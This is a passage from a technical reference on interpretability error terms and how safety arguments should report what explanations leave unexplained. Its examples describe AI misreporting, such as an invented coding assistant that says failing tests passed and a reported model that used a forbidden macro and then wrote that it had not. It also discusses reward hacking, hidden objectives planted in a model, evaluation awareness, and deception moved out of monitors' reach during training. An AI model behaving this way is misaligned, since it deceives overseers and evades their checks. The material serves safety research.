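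The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. In an invented example, the original loss is 2, zeroing raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98.2%. But if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.18, a loss of 2.18 is also what a model trained with a tenth of the compute would reach. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute-equivalent figure because even a very poor reconstruction can score well against zeroing. Their figure is for a reconstruction at only one layer, so a full replacement model could raise the loss more.

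A wider dictionary would help, but perhaps not enough. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a curve to the normalized error of its GPT-4 SAEs, with one term that vanishes as the dictionary grows and another that doesn't. For an SAE with 32 active features per token, the second term is about 0.20. This is close to the 18.6% floor in the curve for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and both figures are extrapolations. The paper suggests that some of the second term could be unstructured noise in the activations.

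### Low reconstruction error, different predictions

FVU tracks the damage to predictions in some comparisons. When Gao and colleagues changed only the width of their SAEs, lower reconstruction error went with lower loss and KL divergence along a smooth curve. The relationship is less reliable when comparing different kinds of dictionary. In GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs did less damage to predictions than other SAEs with the same reconstruction error.

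It is also less reliable when an analyst replaces many layers at once. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. If this is a squared error, like FVU, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the signal. Yet its replacement model matched the original's top token on only 50% of test prompts. One reason is that reconstruction error measures each layer on the inputs it gets in the original model. In the replacement model, earlier errors change the inputs to each layer, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs. The test also excluded the model's most confident predictions, which made the top token easier to change.

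#### Training for reconstruction alone

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that two dictionaries can have similarly low reconstruction error but different effects on the output. They compared a language model with a version trained further to reason at length. At each layer, they kept the original model's MLP block and trained a transcoder, the "adapter", to supply the difference the extra training made.

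Their training objective penalized reconstruction error, KL divergence at the output, and the number of active features. It also included a "bridging loss", which penalizes changes in the output when activations pass from the adapted model into the remaining layers of the real one, or vice versa. Without the bridging loss, reconstruction error stayed very low, but KL divergence rose when they replaced some of the real model's layers with adapted ones. It rose most when they replaced the final layers. A small reconstruction error can evidently lie in directions that the next layers use.

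Measuring agreement on single tokens can miss problems that appear in longer text. The top token from the densest adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model differed from the real model's 9.2% of the time. The rate was almost as high, 8.5%, for a comparison model whose MLP blocks Hu and colleagues retrained directly. But when the models wrote full answers to benchmark questions, 3.3% of the adapter's answers broke down into repetition, compared with 1.2% for the comparison model and 0.2% for the real one.

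The adapters also show why a report of a small error should state what the error is a fraction of. They explain only the change from further training, and the original MLP blocks remain unexplained. The attribution graph for one prompt showed how the reasoning model came to write "Wait" after reaching a correct answer, and it contained no adapter features that checked the answer. Hu and colleagues point out that the original MLP blocks might do some checking, and even a perfect adapter would not show whether they do.

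#### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

A larger remainder can also change the model's output less. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and deleted the rest. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1 and a high KL divergence. Training one linear map per layer to correct the output brought KL divergence below that of transcoders, but FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction lowered FVU but not KL divergence.

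The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no bearing on the model's behavior. That seems right for the terms that improved only FVU. The comparison with transcoders is less fair, because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which they did better than the transcoders.

For an analyst who plans to edit features, a third comparison, between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real block's, may matter more than the other two. A block's Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. At layer 22 of the same model, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that nearly duplicate a single neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, and all the other features together reached only 0.05. So the mismatch in derivatives that Olah found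 in a toy model also occurs in a real model.

### From size to possible effect

Suppose an analyst knows how long the error vector is and wants to know how much it could affect the metric m. To a first approximation, removing the error term e changes the metric by −∇m · e. The size of this change has a limit:

|∇m · e| ≤ ‖∇m‖ ‖e‖

The two sides are equal when the error points exactly along or against the gradient. If the error is perpendicular to the gradient, the left side is zero, however long the error is.

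When activations have many dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and a random error spreads its squared length evenly across them, on average. The part along the gradient therefore has about 1/2,304 of the squared length, or 1/48 of the length. The worst error of a given size, which points along the gradient, has about 48 times the effect of a typical random one.

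Suppose a centred activation has length 100, FVU is 0.15, the gradient has length 0.1, and the model's chosen answer leads by 2 points. The error vector then has length of about 39.

| Direction of the error | Effect on the 2-point lead |
|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 3.9 |
| At a cosine of 0.3 to the gradient | 1.2 |
| Random | About 0.08 |

An FVU of 0.15 is therefore compatible with an error term that decides the answer and with one that hardly matters.

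Real error terms are not random vectors in the whole space, so 48 is an idealized factor. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has the equivalent of about 1,990 directions along which a small change affects the output scores. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 545 to 5,130, which extends well past the maximum possible value of 2,304. If the error and the gradient both lay within 545 dimensions, the factor would be about 23 instead of 48.

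More seriously, an error term can line up with the gradient because of the information it contains. The error terms in the swap tests carried grammatical number, so they were not random directions for a metric that compares "is" with "are".

For a single prompt, the analyst can compute ∇m · e directly with almost no extra work, because the error term is known and one backward pass gives the gradient. The bound is useful where e is unknown, as on prompts the analyst hasn't run. It can also put a ceiling on the size of the bias from freezing, which depends on the change in the error term. If the error vector is at most 39 long both before and after an edit, it can change by at most 78, since it may reverse direction. This doubles the bound to 7.8.

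All of this assumes that the gradient is constant between x̂ and x. An error 39% as long as the centred activation is large enough for the gradient to change a lot along the way. A strict bound has to use the largest gradient anywhere between those two points, which is harder to find and may be much larger than the gradient at x.

### Assuming the worst

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a whole model. It proves lower limits on the model's accuracy, using an explanation of the model's mechanism to shorten the proof. The proof sets whatever the explanation doesn't cover to the values that hurt performance most. The paper calls this "pessimal ablation", in contrast to ablation with zeros or averages.

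Gross and colleagues trained 151 models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992. Each has one attention head and no MLP blocks. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each model.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
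|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 0.999 | 140 trillion |
| Separate attention from copying, and assume the worst order of the numbers | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 0.702 | 2 million |
| The same, without the "mean+diff trick" | 0.349 | 2 million |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row. A guarantee of 0.702 is lower than that accuracy because the shorter proof couldn't exclude some possibilities. Running every input shows that the model isn't wrong 30% of the time.

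The mean+diff trick shows how understanding reduces that gap. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score, where y is 0 or 10, and another part adds −y plus or minus 1. The total is never below −1. An analyst who takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 from the first and −11 from the second, so the lower bound on the total is −11. An analyst who knows that the second part mostly cancels the first can move the −y into the first part before taking the worst cases. They are then 0 and −1, which gives a lower bound of −1.

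The same leftovers can look irrelevant in average-case tests and still weaken a proof, which has to limit everything a leftover could do. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy went only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The direct path from the last number to the output also contributes almost nothing, yet replacing a careful bound on its approximation error with a cruder one reduced the guarantee from 0.633 to about 0.000003.

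Guarantees were generally tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even with proofs of the same length, so the bound can serve as a score for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation. Shortness matters because checking every input leaves no unexplained remainder but also explains nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier research on networks that perform modular addition. One group had described an MLP-only network by listing its behavior on every input, which is exact but no shorter than the network.

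#### When small errors compound

Worst-case bounds quickly become loose when errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues approximated a product of matrices in the attention head with a single pattern, and the error was small. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial.

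Suppose each of 18 steps can multiply a number by 1.1 or divide it by 1.1. If every step pushes the same way, the number ends up wrong by a factor of 5.6. If the directions are random, it is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. A proof has to allow for the factor of 5.6 unless it includes a reason why the steps don't all push the same way. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short reason of this kind that a person could understand.

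A successful proof would justify the strongest claim available, because it would hold whatever the unexplained part does. But it covers only the stated measure and set of inputs. An accuracy guarantee of 0.953 still allows the model to be wrong on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The property must also be defined formally, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" and hard for "doesn't deceive the user". These proofs cover one-layer models without MLP blocks, so they are far from guaranteeing anything about a current language model.

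### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The theory behind this comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, they propose the default estimate

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

and a willingness to revise it if someone finds a connection.

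The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. Known connections between the two events raise this estimate by about 30%, so assuming independence gave a good first estimate.

The same reasoning fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts N/(ln N)² pairs, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that the stated probability covers only chance, not the possibility that we have overlooked a connection.

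For an error term, the average first-order effect on a metric is

E[∇m · e] = E[∇m] · E[e] + covariance

The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero. If the dictionary's errors also average to zero, the best guess is that they have no effect on average. On any one prompt, we expect an effect of about the random size (0.08 in the earlier example) rather than the worst case (3.9).

The default estimate can be wrong even when the gradient and the error both average zero. Suppose both are +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The default estimate of the average effect is 0, but the real effect is 1 on every prompt. The swap tests are a reason to drop the default for a metric that compares "is" with "are".

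#### What an estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For instance, its estimates should add up consistently, it should accept ordinary proofs, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six.

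They also don't expect each new argument to improve the estimate. In their example, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This argument is valid, but it raises the twin-prime estimate from N/(ln N)² to 2N/(ln N)², which is further from the 1.32N/(ln N)² that all the known corrections give together. In the same way, an analyst who corrects for one route through the error term may get a worse answer than one who ignores the error term, if another route mostly cancels the first.

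*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Treating SAE error terms as noise can violate this requirement, since Engels and colleagues predicted much of the error vector with a linear function of the activation. If the predictable part affects the metric, an estimate that ignores it has an error the analyst could have predicted.

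The presumption of independence would justify a best guess that scales to much larger models than proofs do, because nobody has to rule out every possible coincidence. But the estimate is only as good as the search for connections. This is a weakness in safety work, because training shapes all of a model's parts together, and the connections nobody has noticed may be the ones that matter.

### Showing that fine detail doesn't matter

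Physicists often ignore details without assuming either the worst case or independence. They can predict how a gas flows without tracking its molecules, and a set of methods called renormalisation helps explain when such simplifications work. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these methods to limit the influence of whatever an interpretability method discards.

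A renormalisation step averages over the finest details of a system and adjusts the description so it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating the step shows which details matter. If each step halves a detail's influence, about a thousandth of it is left after ten steps, and physicists call the detail irrelevant. If each step instead multiplies the influence by 1.1, it grows to about 2.6 times its original size after ten steps, and the detail is relevant even if its influence started out small.

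In a neural network, this would mean finding a cutoff below which details can't build up into a change in the behavior of interest. Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales. It would address the compounding problem by providing the missing explanation for why small errors stay small. Greenspan and colleagues are more hopeful than Gross and colleagues that such explanations exist in a form people can use.

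They distinguish two cutoffs. A network acquires one in training and represents no structure finer than it. The other is imposed by the analyst's tool, such as the width of an SAE. A small SAE may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Ideally, the analyst's cutoff would be consistent with the network's, and the error term would contain only detail that is also unimportant to the network's computation.

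This research agenda doesn't yet provide a bound for any language model. In physics, distance or energy gives a natural order from fine to coarse, but in a network the scale could be the length of a passage, the depth of a layer or the variance of a direction, and these may give different orders. It's also unclear which parts of a network count as close to each other, and a poor choice could produce a description that is harder to understand than the original. Greenspan and colleagues aim for guarantees "or at least diagnostics", and they don't claim that networks are strictly renormalisable.

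If the program succeeds, it would justify leaving out a specified kind of detail for a specified measurement, but not necessarily for others. A detail that is irrelevant to average loss over ordinary text could still determine whether a model complies with one unusual request.

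## How should a safety argument report the unexplained share?

Whether a missing detail matters to a safety argument depends on what the argument claims. Interpretability results can support four kinds of claim about a behavior such as deception:

- a mechanism for the behavior is present in the model
- that mechanism drives the behavior
- nothing else drives it
- a monitor built on the mechanism works

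### One unexplained share, four claims

In an invented example, a coding assistant runs a program's tests, sees them fail, and tells the user they passed. The metric is the score of "passed" minus the score of "failed", and it is 4 on one prompt. An SAE at a middle layer has an FVU of 0.15, and one of its features is active when the user seems impatient. When the analyst removes this feature and lets everything downstream respond, the metric falls to 1.

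The drop of 3 points is good evidence that the model contains something that responds to impatience and affects the report. The unexplained 15% barely matters to this claim, and neither would an FVU of 0.6, because the analyst measured the drop in the whole model, including the unexplained part. The claim could still be wrong if the edit activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the copying network that Makelov and colleagues described.

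To claim that the feature drives the false report, the analyst also needs to know the size of its effect. Here the feature accounts for 3 of the 4 points. The remainder matters to this claim if it responds to the edit, because an analyst who froze the later error terms might have measured 2 points or 5 instead.

The claim that nothing else drives the false report is wrong. Without the feature, the metric is still 1, so the assistant still says "passed". If the metric had fallen to −1, the assistant would have said "failed", and the false report on this prompt would have depended on the feature. The FVU is 0.15 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the false report depends on the feature.

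A monitor that watches the feature can catch a false report only when the feature is active. If the feature is active in 90 of every 100 false reports, the monitor misses 10. The analyst has to count cases to find this number and can't calculate it from the FVU.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become better at recognizing them and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, it behaved badly about 8% of the time. They could conclude that awareness of the tests had improved the results without explaining the rest of the model. But 8% isn't an upper limit on the rate of bad behavior, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and some awareness may have remained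 in parts of the activations that the vector didn't cover.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Researchers at the interpretability company built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe reads one property and leaves nearly everything else in the activation unexplained, which is acceptable if the probe works as a monitor. To judge whether it does, we need to know how often it misses reward hacking and how often it raises false alarms on the kind of work the model will do.

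### What a search that finds nothing shows

The unexplained share matters most when researchers look for a dangerous mechanism and don't find one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. A deception circuit could still be in the other 70%. The example assumes that we can measure such a percentage.

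We can calculate how much a search like this should reassure us. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a deception mechanism. Let q be the probability that the search would find the mechanism if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing, the probability of a mechanism is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The table starts from p = 20%.

| What the analyst assumes | q | Probability after finding nothing |
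|---|---|---|
| The search covers 30% of the model, and the mechanism could be anywhere | 0.30 | 15% |
| The search covers 90%, and the mechanism could be anywhere | 0.90 | 2.4% |
| The search covers 30%, but the mechanism would almost certainly be in that part | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| The search covers 90%, but training has pushed the mechanism into the rest | 0.05 | 19% |

An analyst who has examined 30% of a model can therefore have better grounds for confidence than one who has examined 90%. Much of the disagreement about whether a model lacks a dangerous mechanism is about where such a mechanism would be.

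#### Would deception be in the part we can explain?

The third row of the table is the hopeful guess that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean, interpretable part of a model, and that the rest is a long tail of special cases and half-learned heuristics. This is somewhat plausible, because a model that deceives people in many different situations has to keep track of what they know and what it is hiding, and a patchwork of special cases might not manage that. But the swap tests count against treating the remainder as clutter, because they showed that error terms in two models carry grammatical number, one of the most basic things a language model tracks.

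*Lurking in the Noise* argues the opposite with a story about a biologist studying a dangerous bacterium. The biologist's model explains 90% of the variation in how much protein the bacterium makes from each RNA molecule, and treats the other 10% as noise. None of the known proteins works above 40 °C, so the biologist sterilizes everything at that temperature. But one RNA molecule unfolds in the heat and starts the production of protective proteins, so the bacterium survives and kills the biologist. The model had left out RNA folding, which also caused the unexplained 10% of the variation.

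According to the essay, evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the part the biologist called noise, and training shapes a whole neural network in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume the remainder is useless to the model. But the essay also concludes that every part of a sufficiently smart model is "optimized to kill you", which follows only if training gave the model a dangerous aim. That phrase doesn't quite fit even the bacterium. As a comment on the essay points out, pathogens evolve to exploit their hosts and spread, and killing the host is a side effect.

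The essay has a stronger argument about training a model with interpretability tools. Suppose a developer penalizes the model whenever a known deception feature is active. Training can then reduce the penalty by removing the deception or by moving it to where the tools can't detect it. In the second case, which the last row of the table describes, coverage can stay at 90% while the chance of finding the mechanism falls sharply. A safety argument should therefore state whether the developer also trained the model with the tools used to measure coverage, or with similar ones.

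#### Choosing which features to check

Barez and colleagues also imagine a safety team that has just fine-tuned a model. The team ranks SAE features by their apparent relevance to malicious behavior, studies the top 1,000, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team's ranking left them out.

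The team made two separate selections. The SAE determined which parts of the activation could appear as features, and the descriptions determined which features the team tested. Reporting the SAE's reconstruction error would cover only the first selection. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the team would miss the relevant feature if it wasn't among those they tested.

The team also didn't measure whether the model had changed. To support the word "safer", it would have to run the same search on the model from before fine-tuning. If that search also found nothing, then finding nothing after fine-tuning would not be evidence of improvement.

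Removing a mechanism that the search has found doesn't show that the behavior is gone either. In another of their examples, researchers conclude that they have completely removed a circuit for deception, but a backup pathway emerges after the removal. This is the self-repair that Gong and colleagues measured in the name-completion circuit. A safety report should therefore include tests of the model after the removal, with nothing frozen.

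#### Measuring the chance of finding a planted mechanism

Researchers can estimate q by training a model to have a hidden mechanism and checking whether their tools find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been taught that reward models score this highly.

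An AI auditing agent had tools for investigating the model, including an SAE trained on general text and a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one language model describes an activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description alone.

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports didn't contain a feature for the idea that connected them. SAEs did not reliably help the agents find the root cause, while agents with the NLA could find it even without access to the model's training data. But the output of an NLA at a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases and never the underlying idea of exploiting reward models.

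Both the SAE and the later NLA therefore missed something researchers knew was there. If either had been the only tool, a report that it had found no hidden objective would have been accurate but misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an advantage that auditors usually lack, because earlier research had already found the relevant feature at the layer where they trained the successful NLA.

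A good result on planted mechanisms may not carry over to natural ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we can verify explanations of ordinary behavior by other means, but that for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the only ground truth is whatever researchers planted. A production model has no planted mechanisms to check against. Failure on planted mechanisms is still informative, because a tool that misses a known mechanism shouldn't be used to support a claim that there are no unknown ones.

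### Moving away from complete explanation

Absence claims would be much easier to support if researchers could explain nearly everything in a model, but two leading teams have stopped making that their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining a model's mechanisms to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

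One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

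This change seems sensible for investigations of known incidents. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted and what influenced its decision. Researchers can test whether a mechanism is present or drives a behavior without explaining the whole model.

Monitoring is more difficult because when a monitor flags nothing, people may take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, which is an absence claim even if the monitor's designers never make it. Lindsey's team bases monitors at Anthropic on tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

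Some researchers remain ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The last layer of one image model once seemed almost impossible to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data.

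If this working hypothesis is right, analysts could study a model's own neurons and would have no dictionary errors to report. The remainder would then consist of the neurons they don't understand and the ways neurons combine. An analyst who understands 99% of neurons individually hasn't yet ruled out that some combination of them produces deception.

Barez and colleagues give a reason for caution even about explanations that look complete. Researchers reverse-engineered small networks that compute group operations, such as modular addition. A second team later found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third team found both incomplete. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and each team had studied them carefully.

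### What developers disclose

The NLA research is a useful example of current practice because Anthropic used the method in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose a good deal about where it fails:

| Subject | What they report |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance in activations |
| False statements | Descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training |
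| Failed edits | Editing a description to change a planned rhyme works about half the time |
| Choice of layer | An NLA can miss a concept at one layer that another finds elsewhere |
| Calibration | Their measure of evaluation awareness supports comparisons between tests but not absolute rates |

An unexplained share of 20 to 40% means that the error vector is typically 45 to 63% as long as the centred activation. This remainder is large, and it is measured on general text. The share could be higher on the transcripts that audits focus on, where a model behaved strangely.

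The share is also a poor guide to which NLA is most useful. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. This comparison is uncertain because the three models differ.

#### What happened to the error in the rhyme experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the formula for their edits, which lets us work out how they treated the remainder. In the rhyme experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and took the difference Δ. Then they replaced the original activation h with

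h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. The NLA's reconstruction error is the part of h that the rebuilt activation fails to capture. It is missing from both rebuilt activations and present only in h, so adding a multiple of Δ to h leaves it in place. All later layers are free to respond. The experiment therefore measures a total effect.

But the formula replaces the length of Δ with a strength that the researchers choose. When the strength was high enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the direction influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction in normal use, or whether a plan somewhere else also contributes. The researchers suggest that the plan may spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

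A claim can also rest on evidence from a different model. In one example from the system card for Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited them, then added a line to its script stating that it had not. NLA descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test on Opus 4.6, using a toy task in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random vector.

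The experiment supports the claim that Opus 4.6 represents the reward and that this representation drives its choice. It offers only an analogy for Mythos Preview's macro, so a safety argument about the macro should claim only that the NLA found signs of such reasoning.

#### Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing tests, and took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The flagged share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

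Two flagged transcripts out of 50 are too few to set a precise noise floor, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The rate also depends on how many tokens the method checks in each transcript. If each token has an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, the method flags 22% of transcripts when it checks 50 tokens and 63% when it checks 200. The researchers acknowledge that the 50-token rule is arbitrary.

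They also report a clear failure on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the descriptions often gave no sign of awareness even for tokens right next to the written statement. A low score therefore isn't reliable evidence that the model thinks it is in a real situation.

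High scores are easier to defend but still need careful wording. The measure changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model toward evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial the prompt looks would respond in the same way. The evidence supports the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, which is weaker than saying the model believes it is being tested.

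#### From the paper to the announcement

These qualifications can disappear when other people describe the research. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic admits in the announcement that descriptions can be wrong, but worry about readers who see little beyond the headline. A regulator who believes that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts might treat the lack of a suspicious description as proof that nothing is wrong.

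#### Completeness in a published safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model can't scheme against its developers because it lacks the necessary stealth and situational awareness.

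The reviewers found steps that lacked needed justification. For example, the argument should explain why its smaller claims cover everything relevant and don't interact. In places, the case attached evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Some of the reviewers' objections remained unanswered. The main claim referred to "Model X" and "Deployment Y", but the evidence applied only to particular model versions.

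The same gaps appear when an argument relies on interpretability. Saying that the parts cover everything requires evidence that the remainder doesn't matter. Saying that the parts don't interact requires separate evidence that the model has no AND or OR gates, which make a feature's effect depend on the rest of the model.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests sorting the simplifications in the same safety case into falsehoods that are harmless for the purpose, useful assumptions, and reasons to doubt the argument. One simplification was that situational awareness has exactly three components: knowing facts about language models, using those facts, and seeking new information about the current situation. The paper concluded that the safety case gave no evidence that these were the only three.

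Treating the error term as fixed is inaccurate, because the real model would have recomputed it. If the analyst lets the model recompute the term and the result barely changes, the inaccuracy is harmless. If the result changes enough to affect the conclusion, that is a reason to doubt the argument. If nobody has tried this, it is an untested assumption that the inaccuracy is harmless.

### A reporting format

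The following six-entry format is this reference's own synthesis. A developer would fill it in for each interpretability result that a safety argument relies on.

The developer states which of the four kinds of claim the result supports, for which version of the model and on which prompts. If a search found nothing, the developer also states the limits of the search. Barez and colleagues suggest, for example, saying that the search found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that no deception circuit exists.

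In a safety argument, analysts should report what they froze or replaced, and what values they used. They should list error terms at the edited layer separately from those at later layers, and also cover attention patterns, rescaling denominators and components outside the circuit. For averages and resampled values, they should name the prompts the values came from.

The developer should report the unexplained share on the prompts the claim covers, not just an average over ordinary text. Where possible, the developer should also estimate how far the error term could move the metric.

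A safety argument should report how the unexplained share varies across prompts, including the worst cases and the share of prompts on which the explanation fails. It should also give the number of prompts tested, because a test of 300 random prompts with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

The analyst repeats the edit in the original model with nothing downstream held fixed, so the unexplained remainder can change. The analyst then reports the results with and without the remainder fixed, in the same units.

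A safety argument should report the result under a second replacement value. If the first test used averages, the second might use values from randomly chosen prompts. A large difference between the two results shows that the conclusion depends on the analyst's choice of replacement value.

Two of the claims need more evidence. For a claim that nothing else drives the behavior, the developer should report how often the same search finds planted mechanisms, and whether training used the search tools. For a claim about a monitor, the developer should report missed cases and false alarms on data the designers didn't use, including inputs from people trying to evade it. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors can fail silently when inputs change, so the developer also needs to repeat these tests after deployment.

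*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) similarly recommends that safety tests of AI agents report how well the available evidence lets a reader reconstruct each decision behind the headline result, along with the weakest link. Readers then judge for themselves whether the system is safe. The same approach suits the unexplained share because no single threshold would make sense for all claims, and a combined score could hide one bad entry behind five good ones.

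Publishing every entry can help people evade a monitor, because the entries list prompts on which its features fail. Barez and colleagues recommend weighing such harms before publishing details. A developer could give the full entries to independent evaluators and publish a version without the specific prompts.

#### An invented example

Suppose the makers of the coding assistant from the start of this section study 400 prompts on which it told an impatient user that failed tests had passed. The metric is again the score of "passed" minus the score of "failed", and it averages 2.5 over these prompts. All the figures in this table are invented.

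| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In version 3 of the assistant, 12 features at layer 20 drive these false reports. The developer does not claim that nothing else does. |
| Frozen or replaced | The 12 features take their average values over prompts with patient users. The error term at layer 20 keeps its original value. In the first analysis, later error terms and attention patterns also keep theirs. |
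| Size of the remainder | FVU is 0.12 on ordinary text and 0.31 on the 400 prompts. |
| Result with the remainder frozen | The metric falls by 3.4 on average, and 324 of the 400 false reports should stop. |
| Result with the remainder released | The metric falls by 2.1 on average, and 184 false reports stop. |
| Spread, with the remainder released | The middle half of the drops lies between 1.0 and 3.1. On 60 prompts the features are barely active, and the drop is below 0.5. |
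| Second replacement value | With feature values from random prompts with patient users, and the remainder released, the metric falls by 1.6 and 132 false reports stop. |

The features drive many of the false reports, since replacing them has a substantial effect in the real model with both kinds of replacement value. But the frozen analysis overstated the average effect by 62% and predicted that 140 more false reports would stop than did. It would be fair to report the effect as a drop of 1.6 to 2.1 points.

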